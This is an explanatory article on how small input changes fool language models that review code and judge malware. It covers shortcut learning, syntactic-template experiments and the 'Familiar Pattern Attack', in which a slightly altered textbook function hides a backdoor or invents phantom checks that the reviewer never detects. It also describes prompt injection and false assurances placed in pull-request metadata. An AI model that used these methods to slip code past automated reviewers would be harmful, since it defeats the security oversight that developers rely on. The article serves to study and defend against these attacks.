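# Small input changes that mislead language models used for security decisions

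## Language models as security reviewers, and what a learned shortcut is

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Code is also text, and software companies now use these models to look for security flaws in code and to detect malicious software, or malware. The model reads code, a file or a message and returns a security verdict, which is a judgement that the item is safe or unsafe.

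A model can reach a wrong verdict because the flaw is hard to find or because a small detail in the input misleads it. In published experiments, changing a few words around the code reversed the verdict even though the code stayed the same. Models also still treated code as a familiar version after a small edit had changed what it does. An attacker who knows this can cause such errors on purpose.

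### What a model does when asked for a verdict

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, write the task as a function f(C, S), where S is the code and C is the context, meaning everything else the model receives: the task instruction, the author's name, the description of the change and the results of earlier scans. The function returns 1 for "vulnerable" and 0 for "safe". A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and S either contains one or does not, so the function should return the same answer for the same S under every C that has no bearing on how the code behaves.

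The model receives C and S as one continuous text and writes its answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. Some models write out a chain of reasoning first, and some can open further files or run searches before they answer. A model can trace what the code does in this way, but it can also produce a fluent verdict without any tracing, based on the general look of the code or the words around it.

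Static analysis, the older way of automating security review, examines a program without running it and applies rules that people wrote beforehand. For example, a rule might follow data from a web form to a database query and raise an alert if no step on the way cleans the data. Such rules don't consider the programmer's reputation. But they are narrow. In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and other engineers at Datadog, a monitoring software company, write that static analysis mainly catches known bad patterns and misses intent, which is why they added a language model.

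Some of the context is useful to a reviewer, so withholding all of it has a drawback. Copilot code review, the automated reviewer on the code-hosting site GitHub, also reads linked discussions of the problem a change is meant to solve. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, this helps it catch code that looks reasonable in isolation but does not do what the project asked for.

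### Where companies use such verdicts in 2026

The most common setting is the pull request, a code change that a developer submits for review before it becomes part of the main code base. A pull request contains the diff, which lists the lines added and removed, and metadata: a title, a description, an author name and commit messages (short notes that accompany each saved step). *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes automated reviewers that start whenever someone opens a pull request, post comments and recommend accepting or rejecting the change. Some assist a human reviewer, and others run with no human involved.

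GitHub reports that by March 2026 Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on its platform, and that more than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. Copilot posts actionable comments in 71% of reviews and makes no comments in the other 29%. A developer waiting to merge may well read the absence of comments as a verdict of "safe", though it is not formally one.

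Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) describes a reviewer that the company runs on nearly every pull request of its own. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Humans still decide whether to approve a pull request. GitHub took a similar approach on 14 July 2026, when it added AI security findings to pull requests for programming languages that its static analyser, CodeQL, does not cover. GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026) describes the findings as informational and says they do not block a merge. According to the feature's documentation, GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, the scan skips pull requests from forks, the separate copies of a project through which outside contributors usually submit their work.

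Datadog's system labels each code change benign or malicious. It looks for hostile intent, while most code reviewers look for flaws that may be honest mistakes. Lamb and colleagues report nearly 10,000 pull requests a week across the company.

The same company extended the system to packages, the ready-made bundles of code that developers install. In *From single pull requests to full software packages*, Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues describe a pipeline that checks npm and PyPI, the public registries for JavaScript and Python packages, every ten minutes for updates to packages on a watch list. A cheap model reviews each update first, and the process ends if it finds nothing suspicious. Otherwise, a stronger model investigates with tools that let it open individual files, and security researchers then check any update it classifies as malicious. The system detected 95.5% of confirmed malicious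 packages.

Malware triage, the sorting of suspicious files by how much attention they need, has moved the same way. VirusTotal is a service that checks submitted files with many antivirus engines, and its Code Insight feature uses a language model to describe what a file does. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports that by 2 February Code Insight had analysed more than 3,016 "skills", small add-on packages for an AI agent called OpenClaw, and that hundreds showed malicious characteristics. One posed as a finance tool. No antivirus engine flagged it, because it held almost no code to compare with known malicious code. A tool that reads prose can catch the harmful part, a written set-up step that told users to download and run a program from elsewhere.

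These services differ in what happens after the verdict. GitHub and Anthropic leave the merge to people. OpenClaw announced in February 2026 that its marketplace would automatically approve skills that Code Insight judged "benign", attach a warning to those judged "suspicious" and block downloads of those judged "malicious". OpenClaw also warned users in the announcement that a clean scan does not make a skill safe. In April, VirusTotal (2026) described experiments meant to make its analysis part of an AI agent's own decisions, without waiting for a human to check afterwards.

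### Learned shortcuts

A learned shortcut is a regularity in the training data that a model uses in place of the reasoning the task requires. The idea comes from research on image recognition, particularly on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a model fail. Researchers identified these more than ten years ago. Communications of the ACM's *When Images Fool AI Models* describes two well-known cases: a model labelled a picture of a panda a gibbon after someone added a pattern of noise, and a model no longer recognised a stop sign after someone put a few black and white stickers on it.

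Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such failures follow from what training rewards, whereas many earlier explanations had treated them as aberrations. Take a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1, and let a feature be any function f that turns an input x into a number. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that it tends to point to the right class. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every input. Ordinary training rewards only the first property, so a model will learn useful features that a small change can reverse.

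In their main experiment, they altered each training image very slightly so that an ordinary model assigned it to a different class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the new images looked mislabelled. Yet a fresh model trained on them did well on normal, unaltered test images, which means that the invisible alterations carried real information about the classes. They did not claim to explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular trained model and do not depend on any pattern in the data.

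*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes adversarial examples as one of many kinds of failure. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. In its toy demonstration, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, so it scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes moved. The paper also describes a medical system that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly by a metal token in the image. In a language example, BERT, an early language model, scored above chance on a test of argument comprehension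 by detecting the word "not".

The star-and-moon case also shows why ordinary testing misses shortcuts. If the test pictures share the layout of the training pictures, the right rule and the shortcut give the same answers. Only a test on which their answers differ can distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues add that more data rarely removes the opportunity for shortcuts.

The term needs more caution when applied to today's language models than to these classifiers. The toy network's one training set was small enough for anyone to see the regularity in it, but a large language model's training text is too big for that. A "learned shortcut" is therefore usually inferred from behaviour, when changing a cue changes the verdict even though the code stays the same. Shahriar and colleagues offer a related explanation, that models reproduce human biases from human-written text. Behaviour alone doesn't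 show how much of the effect comes from each source.

### Instruction, false evidence and familiar form

Discussions of misled models often conflate three things that work differently. Suppose a function copies an incoming message into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the message's length, so a long message overwrites adjacent memory.

An attacker could add a comment instructing the model to report the function as safe. Inserting instructions into a model's input in this way is called prompt injection. The comment contains no information about the function, but it can work because the model receives its real instructions and the code under review in the same stream of text.

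The attacker could instead supply false evidence, such as a statement in the change's description that an earlier step already limits the length of every message. If that statement were true, the function would be harmless, so a careful human reviewer would consider it too. The mistake is to accept it without checking the earlier step. False evidence can be a false assurance, which claims that a safety check exists, or a false alarm, which claims that one is missing. Attackers used misleading metadata against people long before they used it against models. Lamb and colleagues recount that in the 2025 attack on tj-actions, a widely used component for automated builds, the malicious change carried the name of a routine update bot.

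Familiar form can mislead a model without any message addressed to it. The code closely resembles a routine that appears many times in training data, but someone has changed one comparison or limit. The model's answer fits the usual routine, not the altered one. Well-known code with a small change that the model overlooks is a deception pattern.

The distinction matters most for defence. A filter that searches for instructions may catch prompt injection, but it misses a politely worded false assurance. Deleting every comment and description removes the false assurance but leaves the altered routine unchanged. The three also relate differently to learned shortcuts, of which familiar form is the clearest case. False evidence can be another, if reassuring words work as a cue whether or not the code supports them. Prompt injection mostly exploits the models' training to follow instructions instead.

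Real inputs do not always fit into one category. A comment saying that a security team has approved a file is formally a claim of fact, but it also hints at the answer. Shahriar and colleagues point out that ordinary context, such as an author's job title or the phrasing of the task, can change a model's verdict without any explicit attack. The framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how something is presented when its content stays the same.

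### Detection, false positives and discrimination

To test language models as security reviewers, researchers need code that they already know to be vulnerable or safe. Much of it comes from records in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that assigns identifiers to known flaws. CVE-2024-3094, for example, is the backdoor that a trusted maintainer planted in the compression software XZ Utils. When developers fix a catalogued flaw, the project's history keeps the file from before and after the fix, and these two versions form a vulnerable and patched pair.

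Such a pair can test for a shortcut in code, as moving the shapes did with the stars and moons. Alexopoulos and colleagues drew 250 pairs from CrossVul, a collection of 13,738 pairs. The median file had 707 lines, and the median fix changed five lines. The two versions therefore share nearly everything, including style, subject and length, and a model that judges a file by its general appearance will give both the same verdict.

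The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of vulnerable or malicious items that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Discrimination is how well the model tells unsafe items from harmless ones, regardless of how readily it flags items in general. A simple measure of discrimination is the detection rate minus the false positive rate, which is 100 percentage points for a perfect reviewer and zero for one that flags unsafe and harmless items at the same rate.

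In an invented example, a model reviews 100 vulnerable functions and their 100 patched versions. Under a neutral instruction, it flags 97 of the vulnerable functions and 97 of the patched ones. When the instruction also says that the code has already passed a security review, the model flags 40 of each.

| Model and wording | Vulnerable, flagged | Patched, flagged | Detection rate | False positive rate | Difference |
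|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, neutral wording | 97 | 97 | 97% | 97% | 0 points |
| A, reassuring wording | 40 | 40 | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| B, neutral wording | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Model A labeled only three patched functions safe, so it judged both versions correctly in at most three of the 100 pairs. Random guessing that answered "vulnerable" 97% of the time would do as well. A test with only vulnerable functions would still rank model A above model B.

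The added sentence made the model less likely to flag any function, but its ability to tell vulnerable functions from patched ones was zero both before and after. The model caught 57 fewer flaws and raised 57 fewer false positives, so it would look worse if tested only on vulnerable functions and better if tested only on patched ones. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, stayed at one half (97 of 194 before, 40 of 80 after). The change still does practical harm, because 57 vulnerable functions that would have received a second look now pass without one.

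The example resembles measured results. In the test by Alexopoulos and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files and 96.8% of the patched ones under neutral wording. Claude Opus 4.5, which was the best of the six models at telling the two apart, flagged 95.7% and 88.0%. A flag on a patched file is not always an error, because the file may contain some other genuine flaw. A flag on a vulnerable file may also be right by luck. For five of the six models, most of these flags did not identify the flaw that the fix had removed.

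Half the samples in a paired test set are vulnerable by design, but nearly all the code reviewed in daily use is harmless. Lamb and colleagues saw a false positive rate of over 10% in early prototypes, which would mean about 1,000 false positives a week across Datadog's 10,000 weekly pull requests. They later reduced the rate to 0.03%, or about three a week.

The same imbalance makes plain accuracy misleading, because a model that labels everything benign is right nearly all the time. Lamb and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless items that the model clears. Their system's accuracy was above 99.3% and its balanced accuracy above 93.5%. If it cleared nearly every harmless change, its detection rate could have been as low as 87%, which would mean missing roughly one malicious change in eight. The system did catch every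 malicious commit in a narrower set, those behind known compromises of npm packages.

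## Sentence structure mistaken for subject matter

A large language model's training text is too big to search for the source of a learned shortcut, so researchers can train the model further on text they wrote, containing a pattern they chose. Chantal Shaib, Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues did this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (September 2025). They asked whether a model repeatedly trained on one sentence structure paired with one topic will start to infer the topic from the structure, even when the words indicate a different topic.

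In the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, Zewe illustrates the idea with the question "Where is Paris located?", which consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb. A model that has seen many questions about countries in this form might also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same form but no meaning.

### Templates made of parts of speech

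Shaib, Elazar and colleagues had already introduced the study's measure of structure in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024). A program labels each word in a text with its part of speech, such as determiner, adjective or noun. A syntactic template is any sequence of labels that appears in the text at least a minimum number of times set by the researcher. They looked at sequences of four to eight labels. The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share a template of seven labels, although "a" is the only word they have in common.

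Shaib and colleagues found that 76% of the templates in model-written text also appeared in the training data, compared with 35% of those in human-written text. OLMo, whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions, had learned such templates by its first saved version, very early in training. Models therefore learn templates, and the 2025 study examined whether they also use them to guess what a question is about.

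Part-of-speech labels are only a proxy for grammar, since two sentences can have the same labels but different structures. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) used about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same labels but different meanings. A manual check of examples suggested that each sequence of labels usually matched one structure, so the proxy seems good enough for this purpose.

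### Training data in which form and subject coincide

The researchers took pairs of related names, such as Paris and France, from T-REx, a dataset of facts. Each pair belongs to a relation, such as country, occupation or author, which the study treats as a domain. Each domain had only one template in the training data. For the country relation, one sentence frame stated that the first name "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second. The researchers then fine-tuned three sizes of the language model OLMo-2 on this data, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

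To test the models, they left out the second name and let the model supply it. They presented the frame in five versions:

- **Exact:** the words used in training.
- **Synonym:** the same template with words of similar meaning.
- **Antonym:** the same template with words of opposite meaning.
- **Disfluent:** the same template with random words, as in "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under".
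- **Paraphrase:** the same meaning in a different structure.

They also moved pairs between domains. In the same-domain condition, a pair appears in the frame that training linked to its relation. In the other-domain condition, the same pair appears in a frame from a different relation. Together, the five versions and two conditions separate form from content, which ordinary training text nearly always mixes.

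The antonym version may not reverse a sentence's meaning, because when every word is replaced with its opposite, two reversals can cancel each other out. One such frame replaces "have a fundamental association" with "lack a superficial detachment", but lacking detachment means roughly the same as being associated.

### What a correct answer to a senseless question reveals

If a model completes a frame of random words with "France", the meaning of the frame cannot have led it to that answer. The frame's grammar may have, but the model may also have memorised that Paris goes with France, in which case it would give the same answer in any frame.

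Moving the pair to another domain helps to tell these explanations apart. A model that memorised the pair should still give the same answer after the move, but one that relies on the link between structure and subject should not. The study therefore looks for high scores in the same domain, even with antonyms or random words, together with a sharp drop in the other domain. A model that had properly learned the task would do well on the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions in both domains and badly on the antonym and random-word versions. A model that had linked particular words, rather than grammar, to the domain would fail on antonyms and random words even in the same domain.

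This means that a high score is sometimes a bad sign, because the scoring still expects the original answer after the question has changed.

### Results for the models trained in the study

The table gives the percentage of expected answers for the base versions of OLMo-2, which had not been through instruction training before the experiment. The first figure in each cell is for the same domain and the second for the other domain.

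| Version of the frame | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 91 / 35 | 92 / 47 | 94 / 37 |
| Synonym | 92 / 35 | 92 / 44 | 92 / 42 |
| Antonym | 91 / 38 | 91 / 45 | 92 / 43 |
| Disfluent (random words) | 14 / 18 | 28 / 28 | 7 / 9 |
| Paraphrase | 47 / 42 | 60 / 55 | 81 / 55 |

Across the first three rows, the mean drop between domains is 51 percentage points. The 13-billion-parameter model was no more robust to a change of domain than the smaller ones, although it handled a paraphrase in the same domain much better. Antonyms made almost no difference to any of the models, which suggests that the frame's meaning had little effect on their answers.

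The random-word row does not fit the expected pattern. Zewe reports that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense, but the base models rarely did so when the words were random, and the instruction-trained versions also did worse. A familiar template was evidently not enough to produce the answer, and the models seem to have needed wording at least roughly related to the original.

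When the researchers put Catalonia into a frame that training had linked to what kind of thing something is, the instruction-trained 7-billion-parameter model answered "province", though the expected answer was "Spain". This fits the idea that the frame determined the type of answer. But the frame mentioned only a "fundamental association", and "province" is a sensible way to complete it. With wording this vague, the frame's form was one of the few clues to which relation the researchers meant, so a model that used it was making a reasonable inference from its training data. The experiment is convincing evidence that models can learn such a link, but weaker evidence that they would follow it over a clearly worded question.

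### Results for existing models

The researchers also tested models they had not trained, using tasks from FlanV2, a collection of training data that fits many examples into a fixed set of prompt templates. One task, Sentiment140, asks whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral. Another, E-SNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. OLMo-2-7B was the only model confirmed to have trained on these two datasets, and its score on tweets with synonym prompts fell from 85% to 48% between domains.

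The next table shows the results for two closed OpenAI models, again with the same domain first.

| Model and task | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, tweets | 100 / 44 | 50 / 44 | 25 / 44 | 88 / 67 |
| GPT-4o, tweets | 69 / 36 | 50 / 14 | 50 / 50 | 75 / 57 |
| GPT-4o-mini, sentence pairs | 53 / 22 | 58 / 41 | 63 / 50 | 16 / 6 |
| GPT-4o, sentence pairs | 44 / 21 | 89 / 72 | 89 / 74 | 33 / 21 |

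The synonym column shows large drops throughout, but the other results are hard to interpret. On sentence pairs, GPT-4o scored twice as high with random words as with synonyms, which none of the simple explanations predict. The score of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick barely changed between domains on the same task, which the researchers attribute to memorisation.

"Domain" also had a different meaning in this test. The researchers could not see which templates the closed models had trained on, so they counted a template as same-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and as other-domain if it did not. They left out examples that the model got right with every template. This method builds in a gap between same-domain and other-domain results, because a prompt that closely resembles a successful one will tend to succeed too, whatever the reason for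 the first success.

Sadrieh (2026) tested four models in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, and found that the interaction between a phrasing and the specific example accounted for 54% of the variability per example on average. One phrasing was rarely the best or worst for all examples. A model this sensitive to phrasing could produce much of the gap in the synonym column without any link between grammar and subject. The random-word prompts are a better check because they share little with the originals except grammar. With those prompts, the gap is 13 to 15 points on sentence pairs, but on tweets it is zero for GPT-4o and reversed for GPT-4o-mini.

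The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2. They also link the effect to refusal failures, in which a model answers a request its developers trained it to decline.

### Whether later work repeats the finding

Newer models have superseded OLMo-2, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4. The study did not include reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Later work supports parts of the finding but does not repeat the test on newer models.

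*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) is the closest controlled parallel. It trained very small models from scratch on artificial sequences that combined 100 facts with 10 templates, and varied how many templates each fact appeared in. Every model eventually recalled the facts perfectly in the combinations it had seen. But with some kinds of template, a model that had seen each fact in only one or two templates could not recall it in a new one, even with further training. The templates were statistical patterns of meaningless symbols, not English grammar, so the result supports the general mechanism more than the claim about parts of speech.

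*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) linked question templates to an attribute such as a person's profession during fine-tuning. The models performed worse as the link got stronger, and so did most methods for detecting their false answers.

Models sometimes favor meaning over form. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested sentences with nested clauses, like the one in its title. Models without a reasoning mode did better on sentences that described plausible events than on implausible ones with the same grammar, and the gap grew as the nesting deepened. They lost track of the structure and relied on what usually happens. Together with the template results, this suggests that models use whichever cue is easier in a given case.

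Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models more stable. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) found that extra reasoning while answering made smaller models substantially more stable when the researchers edited logic problems. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning variants of Grok 4.1 Fast on ethical questions with altered syntax. The reasoning variant had a lower instability score in five of seven subject areas, but in another it scored 57 while the non-reasoning variant scored 0. The two variants may also differ in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

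*Learning the Wrong Lessons* recommends more varied syntax within each domain of the training data, but does not test this. Behnia and colleagues' results support the recommendation, though more variety can slow learning. Sadrieh, however, found that training on several phrasings of each prompt raised accuracy but did not reliably make answers to individual examples more stable, apparently because different phrasings pulled the same parameters in opposite directions. Methods that resolved these conflicts during training nearly halved the variation in fully fine-tuned models.

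### From factual questions to security verdicts

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* did not test any model on security decisions, but security data could easily meet the condition that produces the shortcut. If most of the malicious samples in a training set came from a few authors with similar habits, and most of the harmless ones from large, tidy projects, a model could learn to recognise the style and still score well on test samples from the same sources.

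*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, shows a classifier relying on this kind of shortcut. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to distinguish code from prose, but all the code was in Spanish and all the prose in English. When given Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted them by language. Its task of choosing between two labels is closer to a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" than recalling a country is.

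Security decisions about code also differ from factual questions in ways that call for caution. A model answers a factual question from its training, but the evidence for a security verdict is mostly in the code it is given. Form and content are also harder to separate in code than in a sentence, because changing a program's structure often changes what the program does. Tests on code therefore need the opposite design, which keeps the form almost constant and changes the content, as in pairs of vulnerable and patched code. The nearest equivalent in code is the deception pattern.

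The study's method applies more directly to the prose around the code, such as the instruction to give a verdict. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models that evaluate text and found low agreement across rephrased evaluation instructions. Human annotators rated the rephrased instructions 76 out of 100 for equivalence, so small differences in meaning may explain some of the disagreement. The result shows that wording can change a verdict, but not that a regularity in training data causes the change.

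The evidence is strongest for the factual questions, where the researchers controlled the training data, and weaker for the labelling tasks, which are more like security review. A direct test would be to fine-tune a reviewer model on code in which style predicts the label, then test it on code with the styles swapped. The detection rate and the false positive rate would need to be reported separately.

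## Familiar code that models do not check

Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, tested whether language models check familiar code or only recognise it. They took short functions that programmers know from textbooks and everyday work, changed one small detail in each, put each function in a larger program and asked the models what the program would output. The models mostly answered as if the function were unchanged.

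Abstraction bias is a model's tendency to give familiar-looking code its usual meaning without following the individual lines. The Familiar Pattern Attack exploits this bias. The attacker alters a familiar function and makes a later step in the program depend on its result, so a model that assumes the usual result also misjudges which branch of the program runs.

### A vowel check without the letter u

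Python programs commonly test whether a character is a vowel by checking whether it occurs in a string that lists the vowels in lower and upper case. In the paper's example, the string is "aeioAEIOU", which lacks the lower-case u. The function therefore returns False for "u", but Bernstein and colleagues report that models give True as the result.

The example requires no calculation, and all the evidence is in one short string. True would be the right answer for nearly every vowel check that could have appeared in a model's training data, so the error looks like a learned shortcut.

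Another of their examples is a function that computes the nth prime number and returns it minus 1. The fifth prime is 11, so the function returns 10 for n = 5, but the model answers 11. Here the model does work something out, but it solves the textbook problem and leaves out the subtraction.

Another example is a function that finds the length of the longest stretch of a text in which no character repeats. For "pwwkew" the correct length is 3. The usual solution contains a comparison that decides what happens when the repeated character is the first one in the current stretch. With "greater than or equal to", the function returns 3. With "greater than", it misses the repetition, counts "wkew" and returns 4. The paper seems to have this example backwards, since it treats "greater than or equal to" as the faulty version and 4 as the model's mistaken answer. A model that relied on the familiar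 routine would instead answer 3 for code that returns 4. The slip suggests that people also confuse such details easily, but it should not affect the measured results, because the researchers scored the models against the output of the running code.

A model's wrong answer about vowels is of little use to an attacker unless the program also has a branch, a step that runs only if the function returns a certain result. If the familiar function would have triggered the branch and the altered one does not, the program skips that step every time, while the model analyzes the program as if the step ran.

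Bernstein and colleagues describe how an attacker can add phantom logic, which the program never reaches but the model treats as active. For instance, a model might conclude that a program limits the length of incoming messages when the limit never applies. The attacker can also hide logic that does run, such as a backdoor that the model treats as unreachable.

Malware writers have long disguised code by encrypting its text or making its order of execution hard to follow. Heavy disguise can itself arouse suspicion, whereas a deception pattern is short and readable.

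### The definition in symbols

Let P be a familiar function that receives a fixed input a and therefore always returns the same value, v = P(a). Let Δ be a small change to its code. The altered function is P′ = P + Δ, and it returns a different value, v′. Write exec for what happens when a computer runs a piece of code, and f for what a particular model takes the code to do. P′ is a deception pattern for the model f if

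exec(P′) ≠ exec(P) and f(P′) ≈ f(P).

The change alters the program's output but not the model's answer. For the vowel check, P returns True for "u" and P′ returns False, but the model's answer is True for both.

The same altered function can be a deception pattern for one model and not for another. Whether it counts as one is also a matter of degree, because a model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so the researchers ask how often a pattern misleads a model.

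The definition of the full attack adds a host program x and a target behaviour t, the step the attacker wants the model to misjudge. Inserting the original function P would make the program carry out t. Inserting the altered function P′ leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, which Bernstein and colleagues write as exec(x ⊕ (P′, t)) = exec(x), but the model treats both versions as carrying out t. This describes phantom logic; to hide code that really runs, the attacker reverses the roles of the branches.

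Unlike an ordinary bug, the attack must leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so the project's existing tests should all still pass after the change.

### Fifty programs and ten patterns

For the main experiment, the researchers used language models to write 50 Python functions for tasks including data validation, security guards, arithmetic and text processing. They excluded programs on which the tested models' success rate was below 65% without an attack. They then combined each program with each of ten deception patterns and gave every combination to each model ten times, for 5,000 answers per model.

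The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model predicted the program's output, and the researchers compared the prediction with the actual output. The models could reason in writing before answering, so another language model extracted the final answer from each response.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the program alone, with the original familiar function, and with the altered version of that function.

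| Model | Program alone | With original function | With altered function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 93.5 | 8.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3 | 77.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.2 | 88.2 | 24.1 |

In the last column, GPT-4o chose the right branch in fewer than one case in ten. A model that had lost track of the program and was guessing between two branches would be right about half the time, so something was steering GPT-4o towards the wrong branch.

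The 5,000 answers per model all come from the same ten patterns, so they carry less information than 5,000 independent answers would. The researchers chose these patterns because GPT-4o misread them. GPT-4o's score of 8.9% therefore shows how reliably ten known deceptions work when moved into new programs, not how often the model overlooks small changes in general.

The researchers made 1,000 attempts to produce deception patterns, with one alteration per function, and obtained 81 working patterns in one set and 88 in another. One set imitated textbook algorithms and the other imitated code from real projects. Most attempts failed, some for reasons unrelated to whether the model detected the alteration, such as when the alteration did not change the output. The low yield also does little to protect a defender, since an attacker needs only one working pattern. New patterns kept appearing at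 a steady rate throughout the run, so a blocklist of known ones would soon be out of date.

### Why the original function is part of the test

Adding any function to a program gives the model more to read and more chances to make mistakes. GPT-4o might fail on the altered prime-number function because it cannot compute primes, in which case its failure would not be evidence that it overlooked a detail.

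The middle column of the table shows accuracy when the researchers inserted the familiar function in its original form, without changing the program's behaviour. Accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 93.5%, close to the scores for the programs alone. Claude lost about 7 percentage points and Gemini 4, while GPT-4o gained almost 3. The models could evidently cope with the added function and branch. From the middle column to the last, accuracy fell by 85 points for GPT-4o, 60 for Claude and 64 for Gemini, which must be due to the alteration.

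But the control does not show that the models traced the original function. A model that always assumed the usual result without reading the function would score 100% with the original and 0% with the altered version. GPT-4o scored close to that, with 93.5% and 8.9%. The two conditions are informative only together, as with vulnerable and patched versions of the same code.

In the August 2025 experiment, the researchers did not make a similarly small change to an unfamiliar function, so the results cannot fully separate two explanations. Models may skip details because the function is familiar, as the idea of abstraction bias implies, or they may be careless with small details in any code. The consistency of the errors favours familiarity, since models have no usual answer to fall back on for an unfamiliar function. Still, comparing familiar and unfamiliar functions would measure how much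 familiarity contributes.

Bernstein and colleagues observed that checks for vowels and prime numbers were easy to turn into deception patterns, while functions that approximate π often were not. They suspect that the effect depends on how confidently the model identifies a function, but they leave the question open. They also did not measure how often each function occurs in the models' training data, so the link to training is inferred from the models' behaviour.

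Like *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) suggests that models retain what a function does apart from how it is written. It defines functional memorisation as reproducing the logic of a function from the training data without reproducing its text. The proposed test runs the original function and the model's version on the same varied inputs, then compares the results, including changes to files and other side effects. The test examines code that models write, so it does not show whether they misread altered code. However, a study of abstraction bias could use it to separate functions a model has learned from unfamiliar ones.

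### Renamed identifiers

The name "is_vowel" implies what the function does. If a model answers True because of the name, the cause is a misleading label, which is closer to false evidence than to familiar form. The researchers therefore replaced the names in the inserted functions with random strings and repeated the test.

Accuracy on the altered functions rose from 11.7% to 18.9%. The paper labels these figures attack success rates, but they are almost certainly the models' accuracy, because the label would contradict the paper's other results and its conclusion that renaming made little difference. On the original functions, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.6%, so the models could still read the renamed code fairly well.

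Names seem to matter somewhat. The gap between original and altered functions was 83.5 percentage points with meaningful names and 68.7 points with random ones, so perhaps a fifth of the effect depends on names. The researchers also report that models still misread the vowel check after renaming.

Random words had a very different effect on the sentence templates of Shaib and colleagues, where the base models rarely gave the expected answer once the words made no sense. But random words destroy the meaning of a sentence, while a program with random names still does the same thing. Its operators, constants and order of steps remain, and a list of vowels is still recognisable under any name.

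### Other programming languages

The researchers also translated the Python patterns by hand into C, Rust and Go. They kept the logic and the alteration but wrote the code as a programmer in each language normally would. For example, a string search in Python might become a list of separate cases. The table shows average accuracy across the three models, in per cent.

| Language | Program alone | With original function | With altered function |
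|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 89.1 | 86.3 | 16.7 |
| C | 70.9 | 79.5 | 24.6 |
| Rust | 77.7 | 78.9 | 19.3 |
| Go | 85.1 | 79.0 | 21.8 |

The altered functions misled the models in every language. The gap between the last two columns is about 70 points in Python and 55 to 60 points in the others. Individual scores with altered functions ranged from 8.9% for GPT-4o in Python to 36.4% for Gemini in Rust.

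Some of the smaller differences are hard to explain. In C, for example, Claude's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 80.3% when the researchers added the original function, and it isn't obvious why extra code would help. Differences of a few points between languages or models probably mean little, but the main effect is much larger.

Translation changes most of the characters in a function, so these results make it unlikely that the models were matching memorised Python text. They fit better with the idea that a model recognises the algorithm. If this is right, deleting duplicate code from the training data would not be enough to remove the weakness, because the same algorithm appears in many forms. Bernstein and colleagues add that many of these algorithms are too central to programming to leave out.

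### Transfer between models and programs

An attacker usually doesn't know which model a company uses to review code, so the attack is more dangerous if a pattern that misleads one model also misleads others. The main experiment tested this with ten patterns, all of which came from work with GPT-4o. Claude's accuracy with them fell to 17.1% and Gemini's to 24.1%.

Claude's and Gemini's scores are in some ways better evidence than GPT-4o's. The researchers selected the patterns for their effect on GPT-4o, which partly accounts for its low score and may explain why it did worst. They didn't select them for their effect on Claude or Gemini, so selection doesn't explain why those two models also did so badly.

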